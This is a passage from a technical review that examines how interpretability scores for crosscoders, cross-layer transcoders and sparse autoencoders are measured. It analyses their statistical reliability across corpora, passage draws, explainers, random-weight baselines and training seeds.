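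This penalty strongly encourages latents to write to many layers. Suppose four layers each need a vector of length 1, and c is 1. Four separate latents, each with activation 1 and one direction of length 1, have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or about 3.05. A single latent that writes to all four layers has a joined direction of length 2 and a penalty of tanh(2), or about 0.96.

The usual baseline is a set of per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP. If the same information stays active through many layers of a model, each per-layer transcoder needs its own latent for it, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one latent from the first layer where the information appears.

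### Why these latents are harder to score

Detection and fuzzing test only whether a description predicts when a latent fires. For an ordinary autoencoder latent, that leaves one decoder direction untested. A cross-layer latent in the first of 36 layers has 36 decoder directions, one for each layer, and they might do different things in early and late layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that some latents contribute mainly to one or a few layers, while others write strongly to every layer through the last. A latent of each kind could fire on the same passages and get the same score.

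When a cross-layer latent fires is at least unambiguous, because it reads only one layer. A crosscoder latent can fire because of any of the layers or models it reads. Suppose a latent in a two-model crosscoder has these pre-activations:

| Passage | From model A | From model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on Tang poetry | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Report on Chinese trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recipe for dumplings | 0 | 6 | 3 |

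The latent fires equally on all three passages when computed from both models, and an explainer might describe it as "texts about China". If a researcher collected examples using only model A's part, the poetry essay would come first and the recipe would not appear. Using only model B's part would reverse the order. A description based on one model could therefore fail when tested on passages selected with the other.

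Different tokenizers cause a further problem. Llama might split text so that "1989" is one token, while Qwen splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken match the shortest spans of tokens that contain the same text in both models, and take the activation at the last token of each span. This worked for 99.2% of the 1,000 texts they checked, but a marked token in a fuzzing test could then represent several tokens in one of the models.

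### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model. For the 18-layer model, they compared the cross-layer transcoders with per-layer transcoders and the model's own neurons, using two tests in which a language model judges latents. These were most likely the sort and contrastive tests from Anthropic's August 2024 update.

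Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on both tests. The scores appear only in plots, with no number in the text for the size of the gap.

Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the neurons, even when Ameisen and colleagues set all neuron activations below a threshold to zero. A higher threshold makes neurons easier to interpret, because strong activations tend to have a clearer meaning, but it also discards more of what the MLP computes. Ameisen and colleagues tried many thresholds, and none gave the neurons as good a combination of interpretability and preserved computation as the transcoders had.

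The scores of cross-layer transcoders also improved with size, but much of that could be because latents in larger dictionaries fired more rarely. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents and an L0 of 88 over all layers, so its average latent fired about once in 114,000 tokens. The smallest had 300,000 latents and roughly the same L0, so its average latent fired about once in 3,400 tokens. The sort test, in which the judge matches a passage to one of two latents, should be easier with rarer latents because two very specific latents are easier to tell apart than two broad ones. Larger dictionaries also trained for more steps.

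The comparison with per-layer transcoders has a similar weakness. One cross-layer latent can replace a chain of per-layer latents, so a cross-layer transcoder may need fewer active latents to reach the same error. If its L0 was lower in this comparison, sparsity could account for part of its higher score. With an equal number of latents, the cross-layer transcoder is also larger. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so if the latents are spread evenly over the layers, the average cross-layer latent has nine decoder directions, while a per-layer latent has one. Counting encoders too, the cross-layer transcoder has about five times as many weights.

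The result is still the best available evidence that spreading latents over layers does not make them harder to interpret. It is weaker evidence that spreading them makes them easier to interpret, because showing that would require comparing scores at matched firing rates.

### Scores for two-model crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard and a dedicated-feature crosscoder on the middle layers of Llama and Qwen. Each crosscoder had 131,072 latents, with an average of 200 active per token. Claude 4.1 Opus described each latent from its ten strongest examples, then judged ten of the strongest passages and ten random ones. The detection score is the share of these 20 passages that it classified correctly, so random guessing gives 0.50.

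| | Standard crosscoder | Dedicated-feature crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection score | 87.77% | 87.78% |
| Dead latents | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Variance explained | 0.817 | 0.817 |

The two designs score almost identically on all three measures. Their scores look high beside those of the autoencoders and skip transcoders in the 2025 comparison by Paulo and colleagues, where detection ranged from about 67% to 84%. But that comparison drew passages from each latent's whole range of activation strengths, while the test of these two designs used only the strongest passages, which makes detection much easier. The test of these designs may also have reused the ten passages from which Claude wrote each description.

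The average also doesn't reflect the difference that the dedicated design was meant to produce, because a handful of latents out of 131,072 cannot noticeably change it, however useful they are. The standard crosscoder found one broad Qwen latent for authoritarian governments and censorship. The dedicated-feature crosscoder found a similar latent and several narrower ones, including latents for Hong Kong's political status, Taiwan's relations with China and Chinese lending abroad.

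A good description does not show that a latent is really exclusive to one model either. One Qwen-only latent with the highest possible exclusivity rating is for the phrase "building material" in descriptions of industrial equipment. It is easy to describe, but there is no obvious reason why Llama should lack it. Both models' exclusive groups also contain latents for hacking, violence and medical misinformation. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive latents do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

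### What a cut-off hides

Jiralerspong and Bricken count a latent as interpretable if its detection score is at least 0.8. They report how many latents passed in the two exclusive groups of the dedicated-feature crosscoder:

| | Qwen only | Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Living | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Living and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Interpretable, as a share of all latents | 78.3% | 63.1% |
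| Interpretable, as a share of living latents | 86.5% | 79.8% |

The published shares, 78.3% for Qwen and 63.1% for Llama, overstate how much easier Qwen's latents are to describe, because they count dead latents as failures. Dead latents never fire, so they have nothing to describe, and they make up 21% of the Llama group compared with 9.5% of the Qwen group. Among living latents, the gap falls from 15 points to about 7. Both groups belong to the dedicated design, so these shares cannot be used to compare it with the standard crosscoder.

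With only 20 passages per latent, many latents near the cut-off will be misclassified by chance. If the judge's answers are independent and its true accuracy on a latent is 0.7, it still has a 24% chance of getting 16 or more right, which is enough for the latent to pass. If its true accuracy is 0.8, the latent passes 63% of the time.

The paper defines the cut-off as at least 0.8 in one place and as above 0.8 in another. The difference matters because scores move in steps of 0.05, so a latent can score exactly 0.8 with 16 correct answers. If that score does not count as a pass, the chance of passing for a latent with a true accuracy of 0.8 drops from 63% to 41%.

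As in SAEBench, a description that is too narrow can get the same score as one that is too broad. A description that misses four of the ten strongest passages scores 0.80, and so does one that wrongly accepts four of the ten random passages. Both latents therefore count as interpretable.

### Penalising interactions between latents

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how the choice of cut-off can change the apparent size of an effect. It examines how much of a language model's computation crosscoder latents can explain when considered one at a time. Because MLP neurons are nonlinear, latents can interact, so the sum of their separate effects may differ from their combined effect. For example, if two latents contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the neuron outputs 1, but adding the outputs for each latent alone would give 3 + 0 = 3.

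The researchers trained crosscoders with 1,536 latents on 17 places in a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories. For each token and each neuron, they identified the latent with the largest contribution to the neuron's input and penalised the contributions of all the others:

λ × average of |f_j (W_in d_j)_k|

Here f_j is the activation of latent j, d_j is its decoder direction, and W_in is the MLP's input matrix. The average is over tokens, layers, neurons k and every latent j except the largest contributor. With λ at 1,000, the largest contributor's average share rose from 30% to 80%, while reconstruction error rose by about 20%.

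GPT-4o described each latent and judged 10 of the tokens that activated it most strongly and 15 random tokens, each with five tokens of context on either side. Sensitivity is the share of the activating tokens that GPT-4o accepted, and specificity is the share of the others that it rejected.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Latents with sensitivity above 0.5 | 95.7% | 95.2% |
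| Latents with sensitivity above 0.9 | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Average specificity | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Latents with specificity above 0.5 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Latents with specificity above 0.9 | 68.4% | 68.9% |

Sensitivity fell by 0.02 with the penalty. It had a standard deviation of 0.16 across latents, and each crosscoder has about 1,500 latents, so the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.01. The drop is probably real for these two crosscoders, but it is too small to matter much, so the researchers are roughly right to conclude that the penalty does not compromise interpretability.

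The drop is half a point with a cut-off of 0.5 and about four points with a cut-off of 0.9. With ten activating tokens per latent, a sensitivity above 0.9 means that GPT-4o accepted all ten, so only latents with a perfect score pass the stricter cut-off.

The two crosscoders have the same width and L0, but the penalised one preserves the model's predictions less well in the second layer, where it recovered only about half as much of the loss as the unpenalised one. It also had six pairs of nearly identical latents, with cosine similarities above 0.99, while the unpenalised crosscoder had none. In the closest pair, one latent fired on the comma after "Once upon a time" and the other on the comma after "One day". Duplicates like these do not lower the average interpretability score, because each latent is easy to describe.

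### Measures of whole circuits

Researchers build cross-layer transcoders mainly to trace circuits, the chains of latents that lead from a prompt to the model's next word. Ameisen and colleagues draw each circuit as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Its edges show how much each node directly affects later ones.

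To measure influence, they replace the edge weights with their absolute values and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

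Suppose an output gets 0.8 of its input from one latent and 0.2 from an error node, and that latent gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the latent by 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67.

On average, Ameisen and colleagues found, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved these scores more than any other change they made. They give figures for a few example prompts:

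| Example | Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark-office prompt | Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trademark-office prompt | Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Capital-city prompt | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Shorter paths alone could explain most of the difference in replacement scores. If every node gets a share q of its input from non-error sources, completeness is q and the replacement score for a path of n steps is qⁿ. Using the path lengths from the capital-city prompt as a rough guide, 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40, close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The cross-layer graph seems to score higher because errors build up over fewer steps, not because each step is much more accurate.

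Whether shorter paths are an improvement depends on what the model does. For a prompt asking which country Copenhagen belongs to, the per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row. The cross-layer graph reduced them to latents in the first layer, which is much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph left out. If the model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

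*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output. Common sparsity penalties encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

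Description scores would not reveal this kind of mistake, because a latent that fires on "Copenhagen" gets the same score whether or not its outputs skip steps that the model performs.

The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. Interpretability scores improved as Ameisen and colleagues made their transcoders larger. The researchers also changed activations in the original model and compared the effects with those that the graph's version of the model predicted. The actual and predicted effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer after the change, but the discrepancies grew over further layers and showed signs of being slightly worse with larger transcoders.

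### Newer cross-layer designs

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed how a cross-layer transcoder chooses its active latents. For each token, the method ranks the latents from all 36 layers of Qwen3 8B together and keeps the 360 that would write the most, whereas an ordinary TopK rule would keep ten in each layer. The new rule reduced the unexplained variance from 27.6% to 27.1%. A JumpReLU version left 32.2% unexplained with an average of 452 active latents.

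The new design also had higher replacement and completeness scores. Zhuo and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, circuits and training speed, but did not compare description scores. Such a comparison would need careful matching. In the JumpReLU version, 41% of latents were dead, compared with 3% in the new design, so its average living latent fired about twice as often (on 0.065% of tokens, compared with 0.032%). That alone might make the JumpReLU latents harder to describe.

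Even within the new design, the number of active latents varies greatly by layer. Layer 16 averaged 14.4 active latents per token and the last layer averaged 0.9. Both layers have 32,768 latents, so the average latent in layer 16 fired 16 times as often. An unweighted average score would count the two layers equally.

### The missing comparison with autoencoders

None of these studies scores a crosscoder against ordinary autoencoders at matched width and L0, so it is unclear whether sharing latents across layers or models makes the latents easier to describe. The comparison would be fairly simple to run, but there are two reasonable ways to match the dictionaries.

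Take a crosscoder over four layers with 65,536 latents, 64 of them active per token:

| | Latents per dictionary | Active per token | Average firing rate | Total active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder | 65,536 | 64 | 0.1% | 64 |
| Four autoencoders, matched at each layer | 65,536 | 64 | 0.1% | 256 |
| Four autoencoders, matched in total | 16,384 | 16 | 0.1% | 64 |

The firing rate is the same in every row, so rarity would not favour either kind of dictionary on average. Four full-size autoencoders would probably reconstruct each layer better than the crosscoder, because they use four times as many active latents in total. Four small ones would probably do worse, because each would have to use some of its 16 active latents for information that a crosscoder could represent once for all the layers. Testing both and reporting the loss increase at each layer would show whether a higher-scoring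 dictionary was also less faithful.

The crosscoder also reads all four layers, and one layer might be easier to describe than the others. The autoencoder scores should therefore be reported separately for each layer. If the best layer's autoencoder scored as high as the crosscoder, there would be little reason to attribute the crosscoder's score to its shared latents.

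## How much scores vary with the evaluation itself

Even when two dictionaries match in width, L0 and firing rate, their interpretability scores depend on the evaluation's text sample, the passages chosen from it, and the language models used to write and test the descriptions. Scoring more latents reduces errors that differ from latent to latent, but not errors that raise or lower every latent's score together.

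Van der Ben and colleagues varied these choices and concluded that the choices together affected scores more than dictionary design did. Changing the passages moved the average simulation score by more than any gap between designs described so far. Average detection scores were much steadier, so evaluation choices are unlikely to explain the larger transcoder gaps.

### Changing one choice at a time

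The study used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. Most experiments scored a BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 160 and changed one thing:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random sets of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
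| Paraphrase | The original description and three rewordings |
| Dictionary | BatchTopK, Matryoshka, ReLU |

Each experiment had a target of about 250 latents and used 32-token passages. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the results don't show how a different scorer would affect the scores.

Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the researchers computed a fourth score called purity. The scorer rated each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the latent's description. The researchers then dropped the passages rated 1 and checked whether those rated 2 activated the latent more strongly than those rated 0.

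### Whether latents keep their scores

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how far a latent keeps its score when the evaluation changes:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between latents, and σ²_within is the variance of a single latent's score across repeated evaluations. An ICC near 1 means the differences between latents are stable, and one near 0 means they are mostly noise. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

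| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description had little effect on simulation or detection scores, but a new draw changed the ranking of latents almost completely. On detection, the ten highest-scoring latents under two paraphrases typically had nine in common, compared with about one under two draws. A low ICC between corpora may partly reflect real specialisation, since a latent for legal terms should be easier to describe on legal text. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

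One latent on Pythia-160M fires on algebra. Its five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, all about equations and variables, and its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The variation in simulation score must therefore come mainly from the test passages. Comparing the descriptions for similarity would not have revealed this variation.

These results matter a great deal for choosing individual latents to study, but less for comparing dictionaries, because errors that affect latents independently largely cancel when scores are averaged over hundreds of latents.

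The ICC also depends on how much the latents' underlying scores differ from one another. For detection across draws, the ICC is 0.18 and the total standard deviation is about 0.056, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 between draws for the same latent and only about 0.02 between latents. If the standard deviation between latents were 0.15, the same measurement error would give an ICC of 0.90.

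### Shares of variance and effect sizes

To compare the choices with each other, van der Ben and colleagues used a variance decomposition. It treats a score as a sum of separate contributions:

score = average + latent + corpus + draw + explainer + dictionary

Each contribution has its own variance, and a choice's share is its variance divided by the total. The published shares, in percent, are:

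| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
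| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The design of the dictionary accounts for 0–3% of the variance, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounts for 15%.

The researchers also compared pairs of designs using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

d = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / s_pooled

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The largest effect on Pythia was −0.44, for simulation, where Matryoshka latents averaged 0.60 and ReLU latents averaged 0.76. For the same pair, d was 0.01 on fuzzing and −0.10 on purity.

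Even a modest d can be measured precisely. With 250 latents per dictionary, the standard error of d is about 0.09, so an effect of −0.44 is nearly five standard errors from zero. The choice of latents cannot explain a difference that large, though an error that affects all the latents might.

### An error shared by every latent

Average scores for the five draws show how large a shared error can be:

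| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.604 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.601 |

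On Pythia, the average simulation score has a standard deviation of 0.24 across draws. Suppose two research groups each score 250 latents from equally good dictionaries, using different draws. The variance of the difference between their averages is

2 (σ²_draw + σ²_latent / n)

where σ_draw is 0.24, σ_latent is about 0.27 and n is 250. The latent term alone gives a standard error of between 0.02 and 0.03, which is what a researcher would normally report. With the draw term included, the standard deviation is 0.34. Scoring a hundred times as many latents would reduce it by less than 1%.

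Detection scores are much more stable between draws. Their average changes by less than 0.02 on Pythia and by 0.005 on Apertus, which is not much more than the choice of latents alone would produce.

In the simulation rows, both language models score best on draw 3 and worst on draw 5. This is surprising because the models have different latents, and separate random draws for each latent should average out. The code most likely reused one set of random positions, so that a given draw took, say, the 4th, 19th and 62nd strongest passages for every latent. A draw that happened to include the strongest passages could then raise nearly all the scores at once.

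If so, the size of the effect is partly specific to this study, and drawing passages separately for each latent would remove most of it. The shared error barely affects comparisons between dictionaries that use the same draw, because almost all of it cancels. Within each draw, the Pythia and Apertus averages differ by no more than 0.07, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.034 across draws, close to the 0.03 or so that the choice of latents alone would produce.

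More generally, write the average score of dictionary d under evaluation e as

S(d, e) = a(d) + b(e) + c(d, e)

where a(d) is the effect of the dictionary, b(e) is the effect of the evaluation on all dictionaries, and c(d, e) is any extra effect on that dictionary in particular. If two dictionaries go through the same evaluation, b(e) cancels and only the difference between their c terms remains. If their scores come from different papers, b(e) does not cancel.

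The c terms can still be large. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, swapping the explainer and scorer shrank a gap between two autoencoders from 18 points to 7. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, draw, explainer and wording for only one dictionary per language model, so their study gives little evidence about how often changing the evaluation favours one design over another.

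### The transcoder gap beside these shifts

The skip transcoders in the 2025 comparison scored 4 to 14 points higher on detection than the autoencoders. On Pythia-160M, changing the evaluation moved the average detection score of one autoencoder by much less:

| What changed | Range of average detection scores, in points |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 3.3 |
| Draw | 1.8 |
| Paraphrase | 1.1 |
| Explainer | 0.6 |

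If two papers made all four choices independently, the difference between their averages would have a margin of error of about ±4.5 points. This is a rough estimate because it rests on only two to five values for each choice. Detection scores were more spread out in the 2025 comparison, so the shifts might be larger there. If they grew in proportion to the spread, the margin would be about ±8 points.

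Paulo and colleagues used the same explainer, scorer and sampling method for transcoders and autoencoders, so most of the error from these choices should cancel when the scores are compared. If the scores had come from different papers, the gaps of 11 to 14 points on the two Pythia models would still be convincing, but the 8-point gap on Llama 3.2 1B would be borderline and the 4-point gap on Gemma 2 2B would not be convincing. The shared method makes the Gemma gap more credible, but the gap could still depend on the particular explainer or corpus.

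Simulation scores are less reassuring because the transcoders' gains of 0.09 to 0.19 are smaller than the standard deviation across draws in van der Ben and colleagues' study. Separate draws for each latent would make the shared error much smaller, but the test would still be worth repeating with several draws.

### Problems with the percentages

Van der Ben and colleagues give different percentages in their text and their table. Draws account for 59% of the variance in Pythia simulation scores according to the text, but 50% according to the table. For detection on Apertus, the dictionary's share is 11% in the text and 15% in the table. These discrepancies don't change the order of the choices.

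More seriously, the variance shares don't seem to measure what someone comparing dictionaries needs. The paper's model includes a term for each latent, but the table has no column for that term, and its rows already add up to about 100%. The shares also don't match the published averages. On Pythia, average simulation scores had a slightly wider range across dictionaries (0.60 to 0.76) than across corpora (0.57 to 0.71), yet the table attributes 2% of the variance to dictionaries and 38% to corpora.

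The likely reason is that the share for corpora includes changes in individual latents, which mostly cancel in an average. Different dictionaries have no latents in common, so a change of design can show up only as a shift in the average. Calculating the shares from the published averages alone gives a different picture for Pythia:

| Score and method | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Dictionary |
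|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, published | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, from averages | 5 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Detection, published | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection, from averages | 45 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 34 |

Overall, the evaluation still accounts for more of the variation in scores than the dictionary does. But for detection, the dictionary accounts for about a third of the variation rather than 1%, because average detection scores vary little, whatever the cause.

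None of these shares is precise. Assuming a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from three designs has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The three designs are also a narrow selection that includes no transcoders. The study trained each dictionary only once, so it can't separate the effect of the design from random variation between training runs.

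The Apertus dictionaries were not matched on sparsity either. The paper reports that 93.77% of the ReLU autoencoder's 65,536 latents are inactive on a typical token, which leaves about 4,080 active, compared with about 160 for the other two designs. Yet ReLU and Matryoshka latents had almost the same average detection score, 0.618 and 0.619. Since the scores barely differed despite a 25-fold difference in L0, they probably wouldn't reflect subtler differences either.

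BatchTopK, in contrast, averaged 0.700 on Apertus. That gives a d of about 0.7 against Matryoshka, although the paper describes all the Apertus effects as small. The explainer experiment also scored the BatchTopK autoencoder with descriptions from Gemini Flash, but the average there was 0.617 and the spread of scores was a third as wide. The two experiments therefore probably selected latents or passages differently, and the 15% share for detection on Apertus may come from that difference rather than from the design.

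The detection and fuzzing scores are unusually low. Detection scores averaged between 0.60 and 0.70 and fuzzing scores between 0.51 and 0.57, while Paulo and colleagues found medians of about 0.75 for a trained autoencoder. The detection prompt printed in the paper includes an instruction about mislabelled tokens that belongs in the fuzzing prompt, which may have made the scorer less accurate. Scores near 0.5 have little room to vary, so detection may look steadier here than it would in a better test. They also differ little between latents, which would lower the ICC for fuzzing. The paper's conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable may therefore apply only to this version of the test.

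### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that, before comparing dictionaries, researchers repeat the evaluation several times and change only one choice, preferably the draw because that takes the fewest resources. The scores pass this check if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the highest-scoring latents overlap between runs at least twice as much as they would by chance.

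They also ask every paper to report:

- the corpus, with its name, size and subject matter
- the number of activating passages per latent and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the overlap between the highest-scoring latents

The check works well for choosing individual latents, but less well for comparing averages. Detection on Pythia fails it with an ICC of 0.18, although the average score moved by less than 0.02. To compare two dictionaries, it would be more useful to repeat the whole comparison with several draws and report how much the difference between the averages changes.

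Some details missing from the checklist can affect a score as much as those on it. The missing details include the scorer and its prompt, the score expected from guessing, the source of the silent passages, the number of latents scored, and any cut-off for including them. Comparing designs also requires each dictionary's L0, width, loss increase and number of training runs.

### Language models with random weights

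SAEBench's test on an untrained copy of Pythia-1B suggested that a score can be stable and still reveal little about what a language model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies with random weights.

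They made the random copies in three ways. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. In the third, they used Pythia's published weights from before training began. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the same token never had a consistent representation.

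Llama 3.1 70B described and tested 100 latents per autoencoder. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained model and the random copies overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. The gap in scores between trained and random models was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M. At this sample size, each comparison has a margin of error of about ±4 points if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, so a small difference could go undetected.

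A transformer with random weights still preserves information about which token it was given. Autoencoders trained on the random copies learned latents for words and fragments such as "tasks", "small" and "lat". These latents are easy to describe and test, but they reflect the input text rather than anything the model learned to compute. Scores fell sharply in the control, where tokens no longer had consistent vectors.

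Heap and colleagues could tell the trained and random models apart by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. They used the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained model, average entropy rose in later layers. It tended to be lower in the random copies, where latents with higher entropy usually had lower interpretability scores. Only the trained model had many latents that responded to a range of tokens and were still easy to describe.

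If training the whole language model barely changes the score, a gain of 2 or 4 points between dictionaries is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one has captured more of what the model learned. The gain could come from a few more latents for single words.

Heap and colleagues tested only autoencoders, so a useful control would be to train transcoders and MLP-output autoencoders on a language model with random weights. If transcoders still scored 10 points higher, their advantage would not depend on anything the model had learned.

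### Dictionaries with random parts

Another approach is to keep the language model trained and make part of the dictionary random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this in three ways on Gemma 2 2B:

- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's decoder direction at its random starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps the encoder directions random, but training can still change the thresholds and the decoder.
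- A soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

The published comparison used an L0 of 160 and 200 living latents per autoencoder, with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. Fully trained BatchTopK latents averaged 0.90 accuracy, and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88. Each figure comes from one training run. With a standard deviation of 0.12 between latents, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.024, so the choice of latents alone could explain the 0.02 gap.

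The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. Training is free to choose u, so the latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction it needs. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn. A near-tie is therefore not surprising, and it doesn't show that random latents are as easy to describe as trained ones.

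The frozen encoder is a stricter test of description scores because it fixes the directions that determine when latents fire. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so the score did separate them from fully trained latents. A sizable share of random directions can still pass as interpretable, as the random JumpReLU baseline on Gemma 2 9B also suggested. But training the encoder raises scores by far more than the 0.02 difference suggests.

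The paper recommends these baselines as a minimum test for new designs, but the researchers did not try them on transcoders or crosscoders. A frozen encoder would be especially informative for a transcoder because it could partly make up for the lack of an autoencoder on the MLP's input. If random directions in the MLP's input already scored higher than random directions in its output, part of the transcoder's advantage would come from reading the input rather than the output.

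### Dictionaries from different seeds

Dictionaries trained with different random seeds can share few latents, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found on Gemma 3 4B. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than ReLU ones, even at similar sparsity.

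Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then repeated the measurement for other designs, with these results at similar L0:

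| Design | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 0.876 |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 0.892 |

Stable latents had higher detection scores than unstable ones and were about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect score. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so rare latents are not always easier to describe.

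The same researchers built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across several runs, then trained it briefly. It averaged 0.850 on SAEBench's interpretability test, compared with 0.818 for a standard TopK autoencoder of the same width. Choosing latents this way therefore changed the score by as much as some design changes do.

The test is hard to interpret, though. According to the paper, 12 of its 14 test passages were chosen because they activated the latent, whereas SAEBench normally uses four such passages. A scorer that marked every passage as activating would then get at least 0.86, which is higher than either average. The paper may therefore have swapped the numbers.

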